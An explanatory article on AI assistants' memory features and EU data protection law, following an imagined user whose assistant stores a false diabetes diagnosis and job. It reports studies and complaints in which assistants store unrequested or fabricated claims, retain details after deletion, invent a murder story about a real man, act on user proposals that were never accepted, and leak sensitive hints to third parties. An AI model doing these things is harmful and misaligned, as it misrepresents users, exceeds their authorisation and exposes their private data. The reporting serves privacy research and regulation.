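# Data protection law and the inferences AI assistants make about their users

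## How an AI assistant comes to store a false statement about its user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs built on large language models, statistical systems that produce text. Since 2024 their makers have been adding memory, which keeps text about a user and reuses it in later conversations so that the user doesn't have to explain everything again. Much of this memory repeats what the user typed, but some consists of inferences, which are statements about the user that the assistant derived and the user never gave. Inferences can be wrong. The assistant can also store a fabricated attribute, which is a statement that nothing in the user's data supports.

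Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. The best-known example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. The EU adopted it in 2016, years before the public could chat with a language model that stored information about them. Lawyers disagree about how well it fits statements that a model guessed or made up. Some think the existing rules cover such statements, some think the duty of accuracy is hard to apply to generated text, and some think legislators will have to change the law.

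Anna, an imaginary user, lives in the EU. Her mother's doctor has prescribed metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes. Anna asks her assistant about its side effects and whether to take it with food, without mentioning her mother. Some weeks later, the assistant's memory contains two sentences about Anna: "User has type 2 diabetes" and "User works as a nurse". Both are false, and Anna has never mentioned her job to the assistant.

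### From a chat to a stored sentence

A language model keeps no record of a conversation by itself. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and an ordinary chat does not change them. For each reply, the model receives only its context, which is the current conversation plus any other text the provider adds. For an assistant to remember something later, its software must therefore save text outside the model and put it back into the context.

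One way an assistant can store text about its user is to save it during the chat. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how ChatGPT does this, using chat histories that users had donated. After the user sends a message, the model writes a reply and also sends a short piece of text to a tool named "bio", which stores the text as a memory entry and returns a confirmation. Entries can go well beyond plain facts. One of the researchers' examples describes a user's fear of failure in big career decisions.

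The other way is to run a background process between conversations that reviews many past chats and writes or revises a summary of the user. A mistake made here may be based on several chats. Suppose Anna asked about metformin in March and for a low-sugar cake recipe in April. Neither request is much evidence about her health on its own, but together they make diabetes look like a good guess.

The software then reuses the stored statement. When Anna opens a new chat and asks for dinner ideas, it adds "User has type 2 diabetes" to the context, and the model produces a week of low-carbohydrate meals. The statement doesn't show whether Anna supplied it or the model guessed it. If the reply mentions her diabetes and Anna doesn't notice, the claim also remains uncorrected in the chat log, where the software can treat it as new evidence the next time it produces a background summary. The statement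 can also be used outside the chat. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use remembered details such as dietary preferences to word a web search.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, called saved memories, which the model wrote during a chat. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes the list as relying on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip. However, Dash and colleagues detected an explicit request behind only 4% of the entries in the donated histories. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which uses many conversations to write what the company calls a "memory state". Dreaming supplemented the list until June 2026, when it became the foundation of a new system that keeps revising a broad summary of the user. Some users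 can switch back to the list.

That summary can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. In an OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT plans a trip to Singapore around a user's dislike of cramped solo seating and a need for air conditioning that it calls "unusually strict". The second detail is as much an assessment of the user as a record of what they asked for.

The new system went first to paying users in the US. On 12 June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) still described its extension to other plans and countries as under way. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that when OpenAI extended chat-history memory to free users in 2025, people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the UK and Switzerland would see a prompt before activating it. Elsewhere, it came on automatically for anyone who already had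 memory turned on.

Claude used to produce one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours, and still does so only for Enterprise customers on the older version. For everyone else, Claude saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for individual users. Claude does not save health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a separate setting, and after that a notice appears whenever it saves something of that kind. Claude does not save a few things, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

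Under that design, Anna's diabetes entry should not arise by default. The nurse entry could, since Claude's memory is meant to include a user's role and professional context. OpenAI's rule on health is less strict, as the company says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user explicitly asks. Such training makes an entry less likely but doesn't prevent it, and Dash and colleagues found health information in the stored memories of 35% of their participants.

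When its Memory feature is on, Gemini refers back to past chats and uses them to generate "personalised insights", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the accompanying questions and answers. It may use sensitive information from those chats. Eligible users can view and edit a memory summary, and they can ask Gemini what information it has about them. Google counts chat summaries and personalised insights among the information it collects as people use Gemini, although Google's software writes them.

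Gemini's memory feature reached Europe in 2026. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* says it was on by default at launch, but by October Google listed Memory among the features for which it relies on the user's consent. In the US, as of March 2026, paying subscribers could also connect Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube, and Google promised them insights about their relationships and the people in their world.

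### Where the statement can live

Anna's supposed diabetes can sit in four places, and clearing one of them may leave the other three as they were.

The obvious place to find a false statement about Anna is a visible memory entry, such as a saved memory in ChatGPT, a topic in Claude or a line in Gemini's summary. She can open the entry, see the mistake and delete it. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

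Besides the memory text that a user can see, an assistant may keep a summary or profile that she cannot open in full. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's memory summary a "high-level view" and acknowledges that it may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may also be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) uses the term "internal" memory for stored information that may stay hidden from the user, and reports tests of five assistants that revealed details missing from the visible memory. Anthropic, by contrast, states that everything Claude remembers appears in the list of topics.

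Old chats are the third place, and probably the hardest to clear. As long as the metformin conversation exists, the assistant can draw the same wrong conclusion from it again. If Anna selects "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT, the information comes up less often, but the original chat remains. If she deletes the remembered information and turns memory off, her past chats still remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns memory back on. OpenAI tells users who want to remove information thoroughly to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to clear it from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Google similarly tells users to delete every chat that contains a detail from a connected app and to disconnect the app, because Gemini might otherwise find the detail again in whichever remains.

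Deleting only the chat can leave the false statement in memory. In ChatGPT, a separate saved memory can survive the deletion. In Claude's current system, memory entries always survive until the user deletes them individually, although the older daily summary dropped material from deleted conversations. Anna could therefore delete the metformin chat, still have "User has type 2 diabetes" in memory, and lose the only text that shows how the mistake came about. In Gemini, deleting a chat is Google's recommended way to stop personalisation based on it. This also works for chats that human reviewers have already examined, but Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

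The last place a false statement about a user can end up is the model's weights. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, and Google trains its models on Gemini chats under a similar setting. Training on Anna's chats slightly adjusts a great many numbers in the model, rather than adding a sentence about her that anyone could look up. Whether a later model could reproduce anything about her depends on how often the text appeared and how distinctive it was. The chance looks small for one remark in one chat. If a trace did remain, there would be no entry to delete, and Jarin and colleagues note that removing it would take special techniques for unlearning or for editing the model's parameters.

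### Four kinds of error

The assistant wrongly inferred "User has type 2 diabetes" from a question about metformin. The question was some evidence of diabetes, since people who ask about metformin are more likely than others to have it, so the guess was reasonable. The assistant's mistake was storing the guess as a fact, instead of recording that the user "may" have diabetes or "asked about" metformin.

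"User works as a nurse" is a fabrication, because nothing Anna typed supports it. Language models generate text that is likely given what came before, and likely text can be false. Google warns that Gemini can "hallucinate", the usual word for this, and present false information as fact. In practice, it can be hard to tell a fabrication from a wrong inference. If Anna had asked for the maximum dose for a patient with kidney disease, the nurse entry would arguably have had a basis, though a weak one. The distinction still matters, because Anna can examine how a wrong inference was made, such as the step from her metformin question to a diagnosis, but with a fabrication she has nothing to examine.

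A third error is to assign the user a true fact about someone else. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Anna does write "my mother has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin", and the assistant stores the same sentence about Anna as before, confusing her with her mother. This error is more likely when people share an account, or when a user pastes in emails and documents that describe somebody else. Connected apps add to the risk because an inbox or a photo library contains so much about other people. Before Gemini can personalise replies from Google Photos, Google requires the user to turn on face grouping and pick out which face is theirs. This is a sensible precaution, but typed text has no equivalent.

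A stored statement can also become false when the user's circumstances change. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a dinner tip while in Singapore and, long after the trip, gets recommendations for places open at five in the morning Singapore time. OpenAI presents dreaming as the remedy. Once the date has passed, the system rewrites "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that the score on the company's internal test of accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. However, the rewriting is itself an inference. If the user cancelled the trip and never told ChatGPT, the system turns an outdated plan into a false statement about the past, which looks more certain than the original.

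### The GDPR rules that apply to Anna's entries

The GDPR covers personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Separate legal tests determine whether a false or invented statement "relates to" Anna, even if a sentence attached to her account appears to qualify easily. Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. This category includes health information and data revealing matters such as religion, politics or sexual orientation.

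Most duties fall on the controller, the company or body that decides why and how to process personal data. For a personal account on an AI assistant, the controller is usually the provider. The provider can be a different company in the same group depending on where the user lives. Google, for example, names Google Ireland Limited as the provider of Gemini in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and Google LLC everywhere else.

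Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person. Guessing at a user's illness from a question about a drug closely resembles this, unlike storing a birthday the user mentioned.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate given the purpose of the processing. Because the purpose matters, a provider could argue that a rough guess is accurate enough for suggesting recipes. Anna could answer that "has type 2 diabetes" is a plain statement of fact and is false.

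Anna also has rights that she can exercise herself:

| Right | What it gives a person | How Anna might use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access (Article 15) | Confirmation that a controller processes data about them, and a copy of the data | Ask for every stored statement about her, including any that the settings page leaves out |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data and completion of incomplete data | Have the provider correct the entries on her health and her job |
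| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion on certain grounds, for example because the controller no longer needs the data or processed them unlawfully | Have both sentences deleted, along with any copies in a hidden summary |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing that rests on a legitimate interest, unless the controller has compelling grounds to continue | Stop the provider from deriving statements about her health |
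| Protection against solely automated decisions (Article 22) | A right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and involve no meaningful human role | Challenge an insurer whose software refused her cover because of the diabetes entry |

Participants in the study by Dash and colleagues used their right of access under Article 15(3) to obtain their ChatGPT histories, along with the memory entries. If a provider refuses Anna's request for a copy of her data, she can complain to a supervisory authority, the public body that enforces data protection law in her country.

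Whether Anna can use the right to object depends on the provider's legal basis for the processing. She can object if the provider relies on a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which lets a controller process data without consent unless the person's rights override that interest. If the provider relies on consent, she withdraws the consent instead. Google lists Memory under consent, but it lists a closely related use, drawing on past conversations to make Gemini's answers more relevant, under legitimate interests. Anna would have to work out which of the two produced the sentence about her diabetes before she knew whether to object or withdraw consent.

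## What studies have found in assistants' stored memories

Nobody outside the companies can count how many false statements like Anna's their assistants have stored. The nearest thing to a count comes from Dash and colleagues' study of donated ChatGPT histories. They recruited 80 regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a third lived in the US and most of the others in Europe. Sixty-five of the 80 had memory entries, 2,050 in all, and ChatGPT had written one for roughly every eleven prompts in the conversations concerned.

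A search of the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save" found that only 84 entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. The researchers attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. That 96% is probably slightly too high, because a keyword search misses requests in other wordings, and the search terms listed in the paper are English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed half of the requests, more than 90% of the entries would have had no request behind them.

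The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It marked 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special category data, most often about health. Special category data appeared in at least one entry for 54% of the participants. In a separate exercise, GPT-4o found psychological content in 52% of the entries, mostly wishes and goals. One entry records that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

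The 28% is the least reliable of these numbers. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model's labels only 74% of the time. The figure also rests on a narrower definition than the legal one, which can cover every entry tied to an account. For example, "User likes Nirvana" contains no name or diagnosis, but it still describes the account holder.

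### How many entries had no support in the chats

According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This number comes from measuring how much of an entry's wording also appears in the user's history. Word matching can't detect a fact that ChatGPT has assigned to the wrong person. If Anna had written "my mother has type 2 diabetes", almost every word of the false entry "User has type 2 diabetes" would have counted as a match.

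A better guide is a second test, in which GPT-4o rated how well each user's history supported each entry.

| Rating | Share of entries | Approximate number | Example from the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% | 1,580 | A user asks for help preparing for a job interview, and ChatGPT stores that they are preparing for one |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 290 | A user asks for cheap meals that give more energy, and ChatGPT stores that he wants to improve his energy levels through his diet |
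| Weakly supported | 5% | 100 | A user asks for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stores that they like Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 80 | A user uploads a file and asks for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stores the user's name |

The bottom two rows together make up 9% of the entries, or about 185 statements, nearly three for each of the 65 users. Two of the researchers rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the model 93.7% of the time, so the model's ratings seem reliable.

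However, some of these 185 entries were probably true, because GPT-4o did not see the uploaded files that might have supported them. The name in the last example may well have come from the user's own CV. The test could also have missed errors. The history that GPT-4o read included earlier memory entries, so a false entry could count as support when ChatGPT stored the same thing again. A wrong entry can also follow sensibly from a chat, so Anna's diabetes entry might have been rated "logically inferred". The study reports no check with the participants, the only people who knew which statements were true.

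All 2,050 entries also come from the older list of saved memories, so they are weaker evidence about the summaries that dreaming now produces. To estimate what a system that saves more readily would store, the researchers trained smaller models to imitate ChatGPT's memory and ran them on every prompt. The share of entries with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%.

### What users can see and delete

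Jarin and colleagues invented two people instead of studying real users' memories, so they knew exactly what an assistant could have learned. They gave each person about 83 personal details, with unusual values that an assistant was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they used these identities to chat with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika, mentioning the details during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats and left the memory in place.

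The researchers looked for the 83 details in the memory that the user can open, then asked each assistant in general terms what it remembered, and finally asked about each detail by name. The table shows how many they found.

| Assistant | Found by any method | In visible memory | Revealed by specific questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 59 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 40 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 29 |
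| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 21 |

According to the paper's summary, visible memory showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. This figure understates the gap because it is a share of all 83 details, including those that an assistant never kept. Across the five assistants, visible memory contained a total of 86 details, while specific questions revealed 174. A user who relied on the memory page would have seen about half of what the assistant could repeat.

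Claude came closest to showing everything it remembered, but five of its 26 details were missing from visible memory. This fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that everything Claude remembers appears in its list of topics. But that statement describes the current design, and the researchers may have tested an earlier one.

To test deletion, they cleared the memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. With memory in place, 35.0% of ChatGPT's answers to specific questions had revealed the right detail. After deletion, 26.7% still did. Those details included an invented user's ulcerative colitis and the approval of their US work visa, which are unlikely to be lucky guesses. Copilot's rate hardly changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%, while Gemini's fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%.

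In a second set of accounts, which the researchers had prepared differently, ChatGPT's rate after deletion was similar (28.3%), but Copilot's was only 1.9%. ChatGPT's problem therefore looks consistent, while Copilot's may have affected only some accounts. Across both sets of accounts and all types of question, every assistant revealed something after deletion, from 2.1% of answers for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. The researchers saw only the assistants' replies and settings pages, so we can't tell from the audit where the surviving details were.

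The audit used two invented people and only free accounts, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. It also counted only how many planted facts the assistants retained and showed, so it did not measure how often they made facts up, such as a job the person never had. But if assistants hide inferences as often as they hid these facts, Anna could read her whole memory page and never find the sentence about diabetes.

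### How false statements get into memory

Measuring fabrication requires a list of everything the memory should contain, so that anything not on the list can be identified. For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) wrote such lists for 20 synthetic users whose conversations with an assistant cover years of jobs, illnesses and changing tastes. Human annotators checked over half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the material correct. The researchers fed the conversations to memory products that developers can add to their own assistants: Mem0 (in two versions), Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. After each session, GPT-4o compared what the product had stored with the list. The test didn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so it doesn't show how often their memories contain errors.

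None of the products scored above 62% for the accuracy of what it extracted, and Memobase scored 32%. Zep has no score because it has no function for listing what it extracted from a session. Entries that corresponded to something on the list were far more accurate, at 86% to 92%, so most of the errors must have been in the extra statements that the products stored. When the researchers added irrelevant material to the conversations, overall accuracy dropped to between 26% and 46%.

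One part of the test resembles Anna's nurse entry. The researchers had the assistant mention false details about the user, which the user neither confirmed nor denied. The products stored between 19% and 55% of these details as memories. In Anna's case, the assistant might have written "as a nurse, you'll know this already" somewhere in a long answer, and Anna might have read past it. Memory software that treats the whole conversation as evidence about her could then record the assistant's mistake as a fact.

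Memobase stored the fewest false details but captured only 15% of what it should have, while MemOS captured 74% and stored the most false details. MemOS also had the best score for updating. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops MemOS.

Almost all the products were poor at updating stored memories. When a user's circumstances changed, they made the right change in between 5% and 62% of cases. In nearly all the failures, the product did not record the new circumstances. Wrong updates were rare, at about 1% or less, but the researchers warn against reading much into this because the product had often never stored the old fact and so had nothing to update.

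Personal agents, assistants that can also act for the user, make a related error. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote conversation histories in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches, and the user moves on without answering. They gave these to two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each running on two models. When the agents kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. The share of all ignored proposals recorded this way is lower, because the agents did not keep every one.

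The same researchers tested a remedy that recorded who had proposed each arrangement and whether the user had accepted it, and checked that record before the agent acted. With one memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% for one model and from 30% to 9% for another. Giving the models the full conversation had not solved the problem. It seems that software can keep track of where a statement came from, but that this information helps much more when something forces the model to use it.

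### Inferences that never become a memory entry

An assistant can also act on a guess without storing it. Research on how well language models infer personal attributes from text goes back to Staab and colleagues (2023). In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an assistant with this ability writes to other people on the user's behalf. They filled the memories of ten invented users with records of everyday activity. Some records pointed to a sensitive attribute such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or financial trouble, but none stated it outright. The assistant then handled routine requests, such as a travel coordinator's question about a hotel booking.

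Another model read only the request and the assistant's reply, then tried to guess the attribute. The researchers subtracted how often it guessed correctly when the memory held no sensitive records. When told to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases, each consisting of five replies. But the attribute was among the guessing model's top three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. Clues included a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, which the booking didn't require.

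The readers in this test were guessing at attributes that the records did support. If the assistant had drawn a wrong conclusion, the same behaviour would spread it. A breakfast request could lead a hotel to believe, wrongly, that Anna has diabetes. Deleting an entry would not help her if the assistant had inferred the diabetes again from old records.

### Which inferences users accept

People seem less troubled by inferences than one might expect, at least when the inferences are right. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users in the US uploaded their chat histories to a research tool that generated inferences about them. They rated 215 of these inferences, reporting an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5 and judging 77.2% to be accurate. This happens to match the 77% reported by Dash and colleagues, but that figure is the share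 of entries stated or paraphrased in the chats, not the share that users judged to be true.

The inferences came from the research tool, not from ChatGPT's own memory. The sample wasn't random, because participants picked half of the inferences for standing out and the tool added those it rated most sensitive. The 77.2% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT or the tool.

Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Participants found 22 of the 215 inferences both wrong and uncomfortable. The tool had taken a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, attached another person's name to a user, and treated a single request as a habit. Another 15 inferences were accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. Participants wanted to correct or remove the wrong inferences, and to limit who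 could use the accurate but private ones.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Several participants also objected to how little evidence the system needed. One complained that after a single mention the system "just holds it as, like, a large core memory".

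*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Li, 2025), an earlier study based on interviews with 18 users, found that many had an incomplete idea of how an assistant's memory works. They worried about its accuracy and wanted to review, edit and delete what it held, and to see how the assistant used information it had inferred. People who don't fully understand how memory works may not think to look for a hidden summary, or to delete both an old chat and the memory entry that came from it.

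Users of AI companions, who may talk to the same character every day, have more chances to notice mistakes. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight people about what such companions remembered. That sample is too small to show how common any problem is. One companion kept bringing up a cold from weeks earlier. Another assistant put a user's academic details into material about somebody else. One user had to tell a companion that a romantic episode "does not exist"; the companion had invented it about a fictional character in their role-play, not about the user. Another user, whose companion treated them as introverted in every situation, reported that explicit corrections could help.

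## The view that existing EU law already covers invented attributes

On one view, the GDPR applies to "User works as a nurse" just as it applies to a mistake in a bank's customer file. The fullest case for this view comes from noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings privacy complaints on behalf of individuals. It has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers. Neither complaint concerns stored memory, but most of the reasoning also applies to Anna's entries.

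The argument begins with the definition of personal data, which is not restricted to true information. If it were, nobody could ever use the right to rectification in Article 16. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that wrote data protection guidelines for technology researchers, concluded in *Fairness with respect to data subjects’ rights* that inferred data are personal data whether or not they are accurate, and that people therefore have a right of access to them. The EU's Court of Justice has also read the definition broadly.

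The accuracy principle requires personal data to be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data. The principle has no exception for any particular technology. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, applied this to chatbots in noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024): "The technology has to follow the legal requirements, not the other way around." In de Graaf's view, a company can't use a system to generate data about individuals if the system can't produce accurate results. On this view, a company that admits it cannot comply has no defence and should stop generating such data.

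According to noyb, warnings don't solve the problem either. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that they should check important information. Kleanthi Sardeli, another of the organisation's lawyers, replied in noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) that a disclaimer "does not make the law go away". A warning may make readers more careful, but it doesn't correct a wrong date of birth. Sardeli also objected to companies hiding false information from users while continuing to process it internally. In noyb's view, the GDPR applies as much to data a company keeps to itself as to data it shows people.

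The claim that inability is no defence seems the most open to challenge, because a company could take every reasonable step and still hold a false statement. noyb can answer that the basic accuracy requirement is not limited to taking reasonable steps. Read literally, though, that requirement would outlaw any system that ever gets a fact about a person wrong, a standard no bank or hospital could meet. A regulator would more likely ask how accurate the data had to be for their purpose and what the company could have done to achieve that accuracy.

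### The Austrian complaint about a date of birth

noyb filed its first complaint with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. When asked for Schrems's birthday, ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date instead of replying that it didn't know. A date of birth makes a good test case because it is simply right or wrong, with no room for arguments about opinion or probability.

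Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct the data. It could block prompts, such as those containing Schrems's name, but this would also block everything else about him. The company added that factual accuracy in large language models "remains an area of active research". Its technical reasons are the main support for the opposing view, that accuracy rules do not fit generated text. Schrems had also asked for a copy of the personal data OpenAI held. According to noyb, OpenAI disclosed nothing about the data it processed, where they came from or who received them.

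The complaint relied on the accuracy principle in Article 5, the right to rectification in Article 16 and the right of access in Article 15. noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate what OpenAI does to keep personal data accurate, to order the company to answer the access request and make its processing comply with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

No authority had decided the case two years and five months after filing, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its AI cases. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement. OpenAI replied to the access request in June 2024, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not for Austria alone, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

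### The Norwegian complaint about an invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving a 21-year sentence. The crime never happened, but some details in the story were right. Holmen has three sons, his home town is Trondheim, and the age gap between the two boys was close to a real one in his family. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a standard reply.

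noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the organisation filed with the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, is narrower than the Austrian one. It relies only on the accuracy principle, and not on the rights to access or rectification. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further, until it produced accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

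OpenAI said that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, because it now searches the web when asked about a person. But the false information may still be in the model, and the complaint points out that the original conversation still exists.

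The legal argument takes up only three short paragraphs. noyb argued that the output was false, that OpenAI should have taken every reasonable step to ensure accuracy, and that OpenAI therefore broke the law. It did not say there which step OpenAI had failed to take, although its request for fine-tuning suggests one. noyb also quoted OpenAI's warning that output may not "accurately reflect real people" and treated this as an admission that the model cannot comply. OpenAI could reply that acknowledging occasional errors does not mean it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them.

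noyb wanted Norway to handle the case, arguing that OpenAI's American company made the decisions about the model and that its Irish office mainly did sales. However, by June 2025 the DPC had become the lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

### What EU regulators have said

Data protection authorities had accepted much of this reasoning years before ChatGPT existed. Until 2018 they worked together in an advisory body called the Article 29 Working Party. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) describe the product of profiling as "new" personal data that the person did not provide. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, endorsed them. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the authorities understand the law.

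The Working Party wanted controllers to consider accuracy at every stage, from collecting and analysing data to building a profile and applying it to someone. It warned that a controller could misinterpret data and produce a wrong statement about someone's health. That is essentially what happened with Anna's question about metformin.

Under the right of access, a controller must give a person the data it used to create their profile and information on the profile, including any categories it has placed them in. It cannot use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse. The rights to rectification and erasure also apply to both the "input personal data" and the "output data". In Anna's case, the input is the metformin chat and the output is the sentence about diabetes. The chat accurately records what she typed, so she could keep it and still demand correction of the sentence.

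The Working Party also required controllers to meet the conditions of Article 9 when they infer special category data from ordinary data. Its example was working out someone's health from their food shopping records. However, it excluded inferences from the right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service. If Anna switched to a different assistant, she could ask for a portable copy of her chats but not of the profile the old one had built from them.

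One example in the guidelines limits how far they help Anna. A computer system at a doctor's surgery places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease. The Working Party says this profile isn't necessarily inaccurate, even if the patient never becomes ill, because the patient may really have belonged to a high-risk group. The patient can add a statement, perhaps with results from a better test, but may have no right to have the profile changed. If Anna's assistant had stored "User may have type 2 diabetes", the provider could make the same argument, but it can't for "User has type 2 diabetes", because that is false.

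In 2023, the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate national investigations into ChatGPT. The taskforce published its interim results in *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) on 24 May, less than a month after noyb filed the Austrian complaint. The findings support noyb's position on disclaimers. The taskforce thought OpenAI's transparency measures were useful for preventing users from misinterpreting ChatGPT's output, but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Reuters reported in *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024).

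According to iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards*, the taskforce wrote that the system's probabilistic nature and the way OpenAI trained it could lead to "biased or made up outputs", and that users were likely to believe them. The taskforce still expected OpenAI to comply. The law firm Ashurst's summary, *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, says that the authorities wanted OpenAI to explain how ChatGPT produces its output and how limited its reliability is, and to take technical measures to prevent or correct inaccurate output. They acknowledged that the system's complexity may limit how far people can intervene in practice, and wanted OpenAI to make people's rights easier to exercise.

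The taskforce's report is weaker support than a ruling. It presented its conclusions as a "common denominator" among authorities with ongoing investigations. The law firm William Fry notes that the report contains preliminary views and covers investigations from November 2022 to February 2024. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), by March 2026 only Italy's authority had published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and a court in Rome had just annulled it.

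### How the argument applies to Anna

Schrems and Holmen both complained about answers that ChatGPT had generated on request. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* raises an objection to the Austrian complaint. Whether or not that objection succeeds against Schrems, it doesn't help a provider against Anna, because her assistant has stored the false sentence, attached it to her account and used it to plan her meals.

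A memory entry should also be much easier to find than a mention of someone in training data, because the software must be able to find the entry by account in order to use it. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint to the Dutch authority about OpenAI's response to an access request. OpenAI eventually supplied a copy of the personal data it held, but explained that its training data had no index of individuals. It could search for a specific identifier, such as the complainant's email address, which it did not find, but it could not find every passing mention of a person. The DPC closed the case after the complainant stopped replying.

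This makes it hard for a provider to argue that it can't comply. OpenAI said it could not correct Schrems's date of birth, but it already lets users delete a saved memory. Compliance would be difficult only if copies survive elsewhere, as the tests by Jarin and colleagues suggest they sometimes do. noyb's objection to hiding data also applies if Anna selects "Don't mention this again" and the assistant keeps the statement about diabetes but brings it up less often. That is roughly what OpenAI offered to do for Schrems, and by noyb's reasoning it is not a correction.

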